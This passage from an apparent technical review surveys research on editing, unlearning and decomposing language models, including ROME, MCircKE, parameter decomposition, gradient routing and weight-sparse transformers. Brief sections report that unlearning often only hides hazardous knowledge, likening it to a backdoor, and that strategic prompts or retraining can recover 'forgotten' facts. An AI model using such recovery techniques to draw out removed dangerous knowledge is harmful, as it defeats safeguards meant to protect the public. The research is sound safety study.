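One interpretation is that facts have no particular location. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) conclude this in *Everything Is Editable* because MEMIT's success hardly depended on which five layers it edited. Hase and colleagues suggest instead that finding where the model carries information about a fact, as tracing does, is a different problem from finding where to change its output.

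The second interpretation seems better supported, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If layer 18 normally adds 5 logits for "Seattle", an edit that makes layer 6 add 8 for "Paris" can make the model answer "Paris" without changing layer 18. Successful edits at many layers therefore don't show that the original fact was spread over those layers.

Successful edits don't show that the fact was in the edited layer either. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the model Alpaca-7B on questions that invite common misconceptions. They selected the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple steering vector at these heads improved the model's answers more than doing the same at random heads. But when they optimised the change for each set of heads, random sets often did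 as well as the selected one, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that each matched this result alone.

Wang and Veitch's finding might not hold for a single fact like the Space Needle's location, because truthfulness is a general tendency. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a successful edit as confirmation that researchers found the right place.

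Causal tracing did help in choosing which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works much better there than at the end of the question. Deng and colleagues compared the two positions on the KEBench benchmark. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method and position of the edit | Original question | Rephrased question |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, last token of the subject | 77.9 | 68.4 |
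| ROME, last token of the question | 44.1 | 23.6 |
| MEMIT, last token of the subject | 74.8 | 64.3 |
| MEMIT, last token of the question | 37.6 | 27.1 |

When questions were rephrased, ROME lost about an eighth of its accuracy if it had edited at the subject, but nearly half if it had edited at the end of the question. We would expect this from the key formula, because the activations at the end of a question depend on all of its wording.

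### Editing the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localisation can inform editing if it identifies the right components. Methods such as causal tracing score components by their effect on the output, which Guo and colleagues think favours those that extract a fact and put it into the format of the answer. Editing these components could change the answer in one format but leave the original fact available in others. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLP layers that first add the fact to the model's representation of the subject.

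Their main test used 1,567 athletes who play one of three sports. They trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 of the athletes, updating only the weights in those layers. For comparison, they repeated this with components chosen by causal tracing, with random components and with the whole model.

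The edits used prompts that gave an athlete's name followed by "plays the sport of". When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over substantially. With these edits, the model gave the new answer more often than with any other method, by more than 40%. They also did best on multiple-choice and rephrased questions in CounterFact, a more varied set of false statements compiled by Meng and colleagues. But when the task was to assign *every* player of one sport to golf, the choice of components made little difference.

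This is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who tested whether tracing a particular fact helps to choose the layer to edit for that fact. For the sports facts, Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for all the athletes in a model. The studies also used different editing methods, and Guo and colleagues put more emphasis on whether edits survive a change of format. Together, the studies suggest that knowing which stage of recall to edit helps, even if tracing facts one by one doesn't.

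*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more recent evidence that internal structure can guide edits. Its method splits MLP output vectors into interpretable features and removes those associated with a target concept. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, this reduced accuracy on the target concept to as low as 7.7%. The method erased concepts modestly better than leading methods, but its edits were up to 31% more specific and up to 38% more robust.

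### Rephrased questions and unrelated text

ROME looked robust in its original tests on CounterFact. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 100.0% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of rephrased prompts. The rephrased prompts also begin with unrelated text, so they test a change of context as well as wording.

ROME loses much of its effect in new contexts, even if the new answer remains more probable than the old one. On the edited prompts, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points, but on the rephrased prompts the difference was 62.7 points. A longer or more misleading passage might eliminate the remaining effect, as in the toy example. ROME averages its key over openings of at most ten tokens, much less text than a typical document or conversation contains.

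Context-dependence is a good explanation for these failures, and it also explains why ROME's edits work in only one direction. After an edit to "The Space Needle is in", the model still retrieves the old fact when given "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", because it never processes the words "Space Needle" and so never produces the edited key. Meng and colleagues note that changing both statements requires two edits.

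Other edits fail because they change too much. After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer in GPT-J, 96.6% of rephrased prompts favoured the new answer, but only 10.3% of prompts about similar subjects still favoured their correct answer, compared with 83.0% before the edit and 78.9% with ROME. The fine-tuning edit depended too little on context, because it made the model give the new answer almost regardless of the subject.

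### Writing freely about an edited fact

An edit can also fail when the model writes more than a word or two. Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, then had the model generate text about him. One passage described him as working with the physician Joseph Lister, and another as the inventor of the first vaccine. The edit affected text beyond its original prompt, but the model made up details to go with it.

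Fifteen volunteers compared passages about 50 edited facts, generated after editing with either ROME or a restricted form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as the fine-tuned model's when judging which was more consistent with the new fact, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

The model invented the vaccine because the edit specified only Curie's field, not what else would have been different. Context-dependence doesn't explain this error.

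Long answers are also hard to fit into ROME's scheme. Deng and colleagues give the example of a question about Charles Strachey's contributions to British politics and law, which needs a paragraph rather than the name of a city. Their method, UnKE, edits at the last token of the question and treats roughly the first seven layers as producing the key. It retrains the last of these layers to produce a vector from which the rest of the model will write the new answer, while keeping the vectors at earlier tokens almost unchanged. They report that UnKE clearly outperformed earlier methods on long answers. But it gives up the advantage of editing at the subject, where later wording can't change the key.

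### Questions that take several steps

Edits fail much more often when the new fact is only one step in answering a question. Suppose an edit changes Portugal's head of state, and someone then asks who the head of state is in the football coach Fernando Santos's country of citizenship. The model has to identify the intermediate entity, Portugal, before it can use the new fact.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, studied how GPT-2 Large answers two-step questions. For each of 100 questions, they replaced the subject so that the answer changed, then restored the original output of one attention head at a time. To measure a head's role in the first step, they asked for the intermediate entity directly and tested whether restoring that head's output also recovered it.

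Of the model's 720 heads, 54 recovered at least 1% of the original behaviour on either test. Fourteen mainly recovered the intermediate entity, nine mainly recovered the final answer, and 31 did both. The median layer, out of 36, was 23 for the intermediate-entity heads and 31 for the final-answer heads. The heads are therefore partly specialised, but their roles overlap considerably, and the threshold for assigning a head to one role (twice as much effect) is somewhat arbitrary.

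The order of these steps suggests why ROME fails. It edits a fairly early layer, at a token where the question names the subject. In the example, the question never mentions "Portugal", and the model may not recover it until after the edited layer has run. If so, the edited key never occurs at that layer, and the edit has no effect.

An edit to the first step can fail for a different reason, even when the key is right. If the edit makes Santos a citizen of France, the new value only has to make the model say "France". Later layers might not be able to use that value to look up the French head of state. The effect of the new value depends on how later layers need to use it.

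Zhao and colleagues therefore edit the components that use a fact as well as those that retrieve it. Their method, MCircKE, has two stages:

1. It joins several facts into a multi-step question, writes a matching question about a different subject, and scores every connection in the model by how much it contributes to the difference between the answers. The highest-scoring connections form a circuit (4,000 of them in GPT-2 Large).
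2. It fine-tunes only the weight matrices in that circuit to give the new fact, and freezes the rest of the model.

Each matrix $W$ in the circuit changes to

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are small trainable matrices, $r$ is the rank of the change and $\alpha$ sets its scale. ROME's change has rank one and affects one matrix, while these changes have rank up to 32 and affect many.

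The table shows accuracy on versions of MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that require two to four steps. "Single" is the percentage of correct answers when the question asks for the edited fact directly, and "multi" is the percentage for multi-step questions. CaKE, the strongest earlier method in most of these tests, fine-tunes the model on artificial multi-step questions that use the new fact.

| Model | ROME, single | ROME, multi | CaKE, single | CaKE, multi | MCircKE, single | MCircKE, multi |
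|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 53.0 | 15.0 | 71.7 | 35.0 | 64.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 61.5 | 12.5 | 76.7 | 40.5 | 73.9 | 49.0 |
| GPT-J | 52.5 | 23.2 | 85.3 | 56.3 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.8 | 39.0 | 84.5 | 35.4 | 87.9 | 46.2 |

MCircKE did best on multi-step questions in all four models, though it led CaKE by only 3 points in GPT-J. In Qwen2.5-7B, the newest of the four, accuracy after MCircKE edits was 88% on direct questions but below 50% on multi-step ones.

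On 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large, editing the circuit gave 67.7% accuracy on multi-step questions. Updating the whole model gave 39.3%, updating only the MLPs gave 26.0%, and updating the same number of random connections gave 15.1%. The poor result for MLPs alone supports the idea that attention heads also have to change. Direct recall needed far fewer connections. With 100 to 300 connections, accuracy on direct questions stayed around 62%, but accuracy on four-step questions fell to about 25%.

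The main reservation about MCircKE is that it builds its circuit from a multi-step question about the facts being tested. Someone who corrects a single fact usually won't know which chains of reasoning will later depend on it. The circuits for different facts overlapped considerably more than random sets of components would, so a circuit found for one question might be useful for others. Zhao and colleagues leave that to future work.

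### Damage from many edits

Zhao and colleagues tested single edits and say they don't know whether their method could support thousands of edits in succession. Each edit slightly changes the values of unrelated keys, and these changes accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each edit changes the value of one particular unrelated key by 2% of a full edit, in a random direction. After one edit, the effect is negligible. After 2,500 edits, the changes typically add up to $\sqrt{2500} \times 2\% = 100\%$, as large as a full edit.

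Context-dependence contributes to this damage but is not its main cause, since the damage would occur even if each fact always had the same key. It contributes because an edit in an early layer changes the activations that later layers receive, which changes the keys for facts edited in those layers.

To limit the damage from edits, AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that should leave existing knowledge alone, and WISE stores new facts in a separate memory. Both scored less than 12% on multi-step questions in the tests on GPT-2 models, so preventing interference doesn't by itself make an edit usable in reasoning.

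Making edits in succession isn't always worse than making them together. Guo and colleagues edited 64 CounterFact facts in four groups of 16, and the edits held up slightly better on multiple-choice questions than when they edited whole sets at once. But we can't infer much about thousands of edits from 64.

### Removing a fact or hiding it

When an edit works by outweighing the old answer, much of what produced that answer remains in the model. This matters a great deal for unlearning, which aims to remove private or dangerous knowledge, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to correct an outdated fact.

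Guo and colleagues checked whether knowledge of the athletes' original sports remained after their edits. After edits to the components selected by causal tracing, classifiers could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. They then retrained the models on the correct sports for half of the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Editing the lookup layers therefore removed more of the knowledge, but not necessarily all of it.

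Recent studies have found similar problems with unlearning methods. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge. They also suggest that unlearning which generalises tends to work like a backdoor, in which certain kinds of input trigger a special response. On this account, the model still has the knowledge but behaves differently when it detects the forbidden subject.

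Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that standard tests can suggest a model has forgotten something that different questions or strategic prompts still draw out. If unlearning depends on the model recognising a subject, it can fail wherever the model doesn't recognise that subject, and a test that uses only familiar wordings won't find those failures.

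## Can models be decomposed or trained so that each part keeps one role?

Pruning and editing would be much easier if each part of a model did the same job in every context. One way to get closer to this is to look for better units than heads and neurons in an existing model. Another is to train a model so that chosen parts have assigned roles from the start.

The search for better units matters most for attention, because a single attention head can do several unrelated jobs. For MLP layers, by contrast, some researchers now argue that neurons are good enough units.

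### Splitting attention into simpler pieces

Researchers have tried three main ways to split up an attention layer. An attention-output autoencoder keeps the heads unchanged and splits their output into learned features. A multi-token transcoder replaces the layer with learned features that each move information using a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, also replaces the layer but learns new attention patterns, each shared by a group of features.

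Luger and colleagues point out that all three methods have the same kind of output. Each feature writes in only one direction, so its OV half has rank one. If piece *k* reads along the direction $r_k$ and writes along $w_k$, the layer's OV half becomes

$$x\,W_{OV} \approx \sum_k (x \cdot r_k)\, w_k$$

This works well for the line-width head, which writes one thing when it links two newlines and another when it links two parts of a year. It could also work for a role that several heads share, because their outputs add up to one direction.

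This kind of decomposition works badly for copying, because copying different words requires writing in different directions. A head of width 64 can be written exactly as a sum of 64 pieces, but each would respond to a mixture of many tokens. These methods favor rarely active pieces, so they tend to produce a separate piece for each token or group of tokens, like the hundreds of induction features in GPT-2 small. They split succession in the same way. Removing copying from a model would require finding all the pieces, even though one short description covers them.

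Luger and colleagues think an ideal method would split the line-width head into three units but keep the answer-selection head as one unit of high rank. They suspect that no sum of rank-one heads can approximate every real head well. Most units may need a rank of only two to six, which researchers have some experience interpreting, but others could need nearly the full width of a head. A unit might also span several heads.

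Another difficulty is that tokens compete for a head's attention. A head can follow the rule "attend to A if there is one, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score than B. Studying one pair of tokens at a time, as Luger and colleagues mostly did, would miss this rule.

These replacements also introduce errors. Kamath and colleagues tried attention-output autoencoders and multi-token transcoders in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the explanations. The team used autoencoders on the residual stream instead, but the resulting account of the MLP layers may apply only to the prompt being studied.

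### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the model's weight matrices instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduced a version called VPD and applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, and a second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. If $g_c$ is the importance of piece *c*, the model should give nearly the same output with any matrix of the form

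$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be on, partly on or off, in any combination with the other unimportant pieces. During training, the method searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

This is a much stricter test than switching off all the unimportant pieces at once, which could miss two pieces whose effects cancel out, as those of Wang's writers and cancellers nearly did. VPD has to count both pieces as important because switching off either one alone changes the output.

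The strict test also makes the method less likely to split one general job into many narrow pieces. If several overlapping pieces each did the job for a different kind of text, leaving the supposedly unimportant ones on would make the output too large. The method always used about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces when the number available was varied from half to four times the usual amount, whereas the number of features that transcoders used rose roughly in line with the number available.

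The main decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. For example, one piece of a key matrix responded to the word "it", and another responded to words such as "there" that often come before "is".

Attention to recent tokens depended mainly on one query piece and one key piece, which operated across several heads. Removing their interaction eliminated that attention in every head that had a substantial amount of it. This is good evidence that heads can share a mechanism. Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that makes sense only when one looks at several heads together, and this isn't quite an example, because attention to the previous token is easy to recognise in a single head.

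The decomposition is far from exact. Keeping only the pieces with some importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also fails the strict test, because a thorough enough search finds combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that drastically change the output. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Some pieces also seemed to have two unrelated roles, depending on whether the input pointed along their reading direction or against it.

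The researchers tried one edit. They found six pieces in an MLP layer that responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly responded to the same character elsewhere. They changed the output of one piece so that it promoted the letter "o", which turns the emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, but a small fine-tuned change to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, had fewer side effects both near emoticons and in other text. When trained on only ten examples, the fine-tuned change had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers chose this task because the model seemed to have pieces devoted to it, so most edits would probably be harder.

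Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied decomposition to larger models by training it differently. Their method, ASPD, learns features of the residual stream and pairs each feature with one piece of a weight matrix. That piece is on only when its feature is active. ASPD also directly compares the pieces' total output with the original matrix's output, whereas VPD relies on the output of the whole model.

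To test whether the pieces were interpretable, researchers gave a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model and matrix | VPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, an MLP input matrix | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B, an MLP output matrix | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, an attention output matrix | 22% | 57% |

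VPD did no better than guessing on Gemma and hardly better on Qwen. The developers of a competing method ran these tests and applied VPD to single matrices, so the results may not show the best VPD could do at this scale. But its scores on the larger models stayed close to chance even with settings more favourable to it.

ASPD's pieces were also better targets for edits than VPD's. Cao and colleagues picked a feature, deleted the pieces that affected it most, and divided the change in that feature by the change in all the others. In Qwen3-8B, this ratio was 6.7 times as high for ASPD's pieces as for random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for VPD's. ASPD's ratio was still only 0.053, so even these edits were not very selective.

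ASPD drops VPD's requirement that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination, because the requirement had mixed or negative effects in these tests. A piece's weights fix what it reads and writes, but they don't show when it is on. A separate network determines that at each token, based on the context.

### Can weights be read without the context?

If every unit had one meaning, we might be able to understand a model just by reading the weights between its units, as one reads a computer program. Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic tested this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), using a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder to split the MLP into 4,096 features, then calculated the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other unit it could reach. This produced about 331 million "virtual weights",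 over a hundred times the model's parameter count.

Virtual weights are hard to read because the residual stream is narrow. This model has 4,096 tokens but only 256 dimensions, so the tokens' directions have to overlap, and some pairs of tokens end up with a large weight between them by accident. For example, the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the largest direct weight from the prompt's last token, "IN", promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues call such useless or harmful weights interference weights.

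They measured how much each weight matters in two ways. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. *Effectiveness* ignores whether the change is good or bad and estimates how far the weight moves the model's predictions:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here *a* lists how much the weight adds to each logit, and the variance is taken over the model's predicted probabilities *p*. If the weight adds *w* to the logit of only one token, which has probability *q*, the variance is $w^2 q(1-q)$. Suppose one weight adds 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3. Their scores are about 0.00045 and 0.105, so the smaller weight has more than 200 times the effect. A large weight can have almost no effect when other parts of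 the model have already made the token it promotes very unlikely.

This happened in the real model. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But nearly half of a random sample of weights helped on average, which implies well over 100 million helpful weights in a one-layer model. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require only about 2.4% of the weights, but keeping 99% would require 13.6%.

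Even when the units are fairly interpretable, a weight's size isn't a reliable guide to its role. The weight is the same in every context, but its effect depends on which tokens are plausible, and a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues think the model might look much simpler with better units, such as languages or parts of speech instead of individual tokens. Some of their transcoder's features were also polysemantic, and the four attention heads, which they kept whole, probably were too.

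### Training a role into chosen weights

A neural network normally learns by calculating a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss, and then adjusting all the weights together. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of these gradients so that only chosen parts of the model learn from chosen data. The model still uses all its parts to make predictions.

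They first tried to give one dimension of the residual stream a fixed meaning. In a 303-million-parameter model, whenever the next token was "California", they let gradients through only that dimension in layers 6 to 18. After training, the token that the dimension promoted most was "California", followed by related ones such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Adding to the dimension's value made the model write about California.

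The related words matter because nobody had assigned them to that dimension. Cloud and colleagues call this "absorption". Their explanation is that once a part has learned something useful from the labelled text, it also helps on similar unlabelled text, so training does less to teach the same thing to the rest of the model. The role can therefore extend beyond the labelled examples, though its boundaries may not be the ones the developer wanted.

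Their largest model had 700 million parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and confined what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons were evidently used for a lot besides virology.

The researchers then repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text, and tested whether its knowledge of virology returned after training on two biology texts. The loss on hazardous biology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The difference was almost as large when they excluded the 20 chosen tokens, so the removal affected more than the labeled tokens. But a rise of 0.18 makes each correct token only about 17% less probable on average, which is far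 from a complete loss of knowledge about the subject.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on this with a method called SGTM. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. The training depended on the label of each article:

- **Biology:** the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights learn from it.
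- **Confidently not biology:** the reserved weights are zero, so the rest of the model has to manage without them.
- **Unlabelled:** training proceeds as usual.

Most of the articles not labelled as biology went into the unlabelled group. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Because the model had been trained to work without these weights, deleting them should damage other abilities much less than deletion did in the virology experiment.

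At any given level of general performance, models trained with SGTM predicted biology text worse, as intended, than models trained on data with the biology articles filtered out. This was also true when the filter removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. Filtering out only biology articles can miss biology in other articles, such as those about medicine, and removing those articles too loses a lot of other knowledge. SGTM needed about 5–6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

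The knowledge was also hard to restore. The SGTM model needed about 92 million tokens of further biology training to match an ordinary model's performance, the same as a broadly filtered model. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after training, needed only 13 million. However, SGTM's general performance was slightly worse than that of the filtered models. When the researchers compared it with a narrowly filtered model of similar general ability, the two ended up relearning at much the same rate.

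In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues tested whether the reserved weights also absorb unlabelled text. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with some weights reserved for Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the rest of the model learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of less than 1%. Leakage was lower in larger models. The gradients showed more directly that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish.

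This is the best evidence here that training can give part of a model a role that extends to unlabelled data. But the unlabelled Spanish came from the same collection of stories as the labelled text, so the experiment didn't test very different inputs. The models were also too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. The researchers expect that a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

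### Training with very few weights

Gradient routing fixes the role of one part of a model but doesn't simplify the rest. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to simplify every part by allowing only a few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many different computations.

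They trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuits that could do 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has two neurons, one that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them.

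Gao and colleagues also checked whether each part of this circuit kept the same meaning across all the training data. Some did, but others also responded to unrelated things. Sparse training makes stable meanings more common but doesn't guarantee them.

A second circuit shows that even a part with a simple, known function can have an unreliable effect. The circuit predicts whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the previous tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model closes two brackets if the average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. In a longer list, with two opening brackets among 40 tokens, the same averaging gives 0.05, so the model wrongly closes only one.

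Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A stable function is therefore useful even when its effect varies, because anyone who understands the function can work out where it will fail.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tried to explain weights one at a time and succeeded for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. However, Turner and colleagues describe a replication by Drori in which small, interpretable circuits from sparse models did not reflect the models' computation. Finding a small circuit is therefore not enough to show that the explanation is right.

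Sparse training takes much more compute than gradient routing. Gao and colleagues call their models extremely inefficient to train and run, and don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. To try to get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between the two models' activations, but the results are preliminary.

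### What pruning and editing would gain

Units with one role would help editing more than pruning. If a piece of a matrix had one role, someone could change its output and know which contexts the change would affect. But removing a rank-one piece leaves the matrix the same size, so it saves no computation by itself. Running only the 205 or so pieces that matter at each token would save a lot of computation, but VPD's importance network, which identifies them, needs activations from a full run of the model. Turner's virtual weights don't help compress the model either, because they are products of the model's matrices and can't be removed individually. Even after losing 70% of its weights, the expanded model would have about 100 million, compared with 2.9 million in the original.

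Gradient routing is closer to a practical form of pruning, at least for abilities that a developer already knows may need to be removed. One training run could provide a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. Gradient routing would be much less useful for correcting facts, because nobody can reserve weights in advance for every fact that might be wrong, and reserving weights for a whole subject doesn't separate the facts within it.

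Sparse weights would in principle help with both pruning and editing. Most of the connections are already gone, and someone editing the model could trace the few that remain to see what else a change would affect. Gao and colleagues' circuits are small enough to trace by hand, but each took a researcher about a day, for a task as simple as closing a quotation mark.
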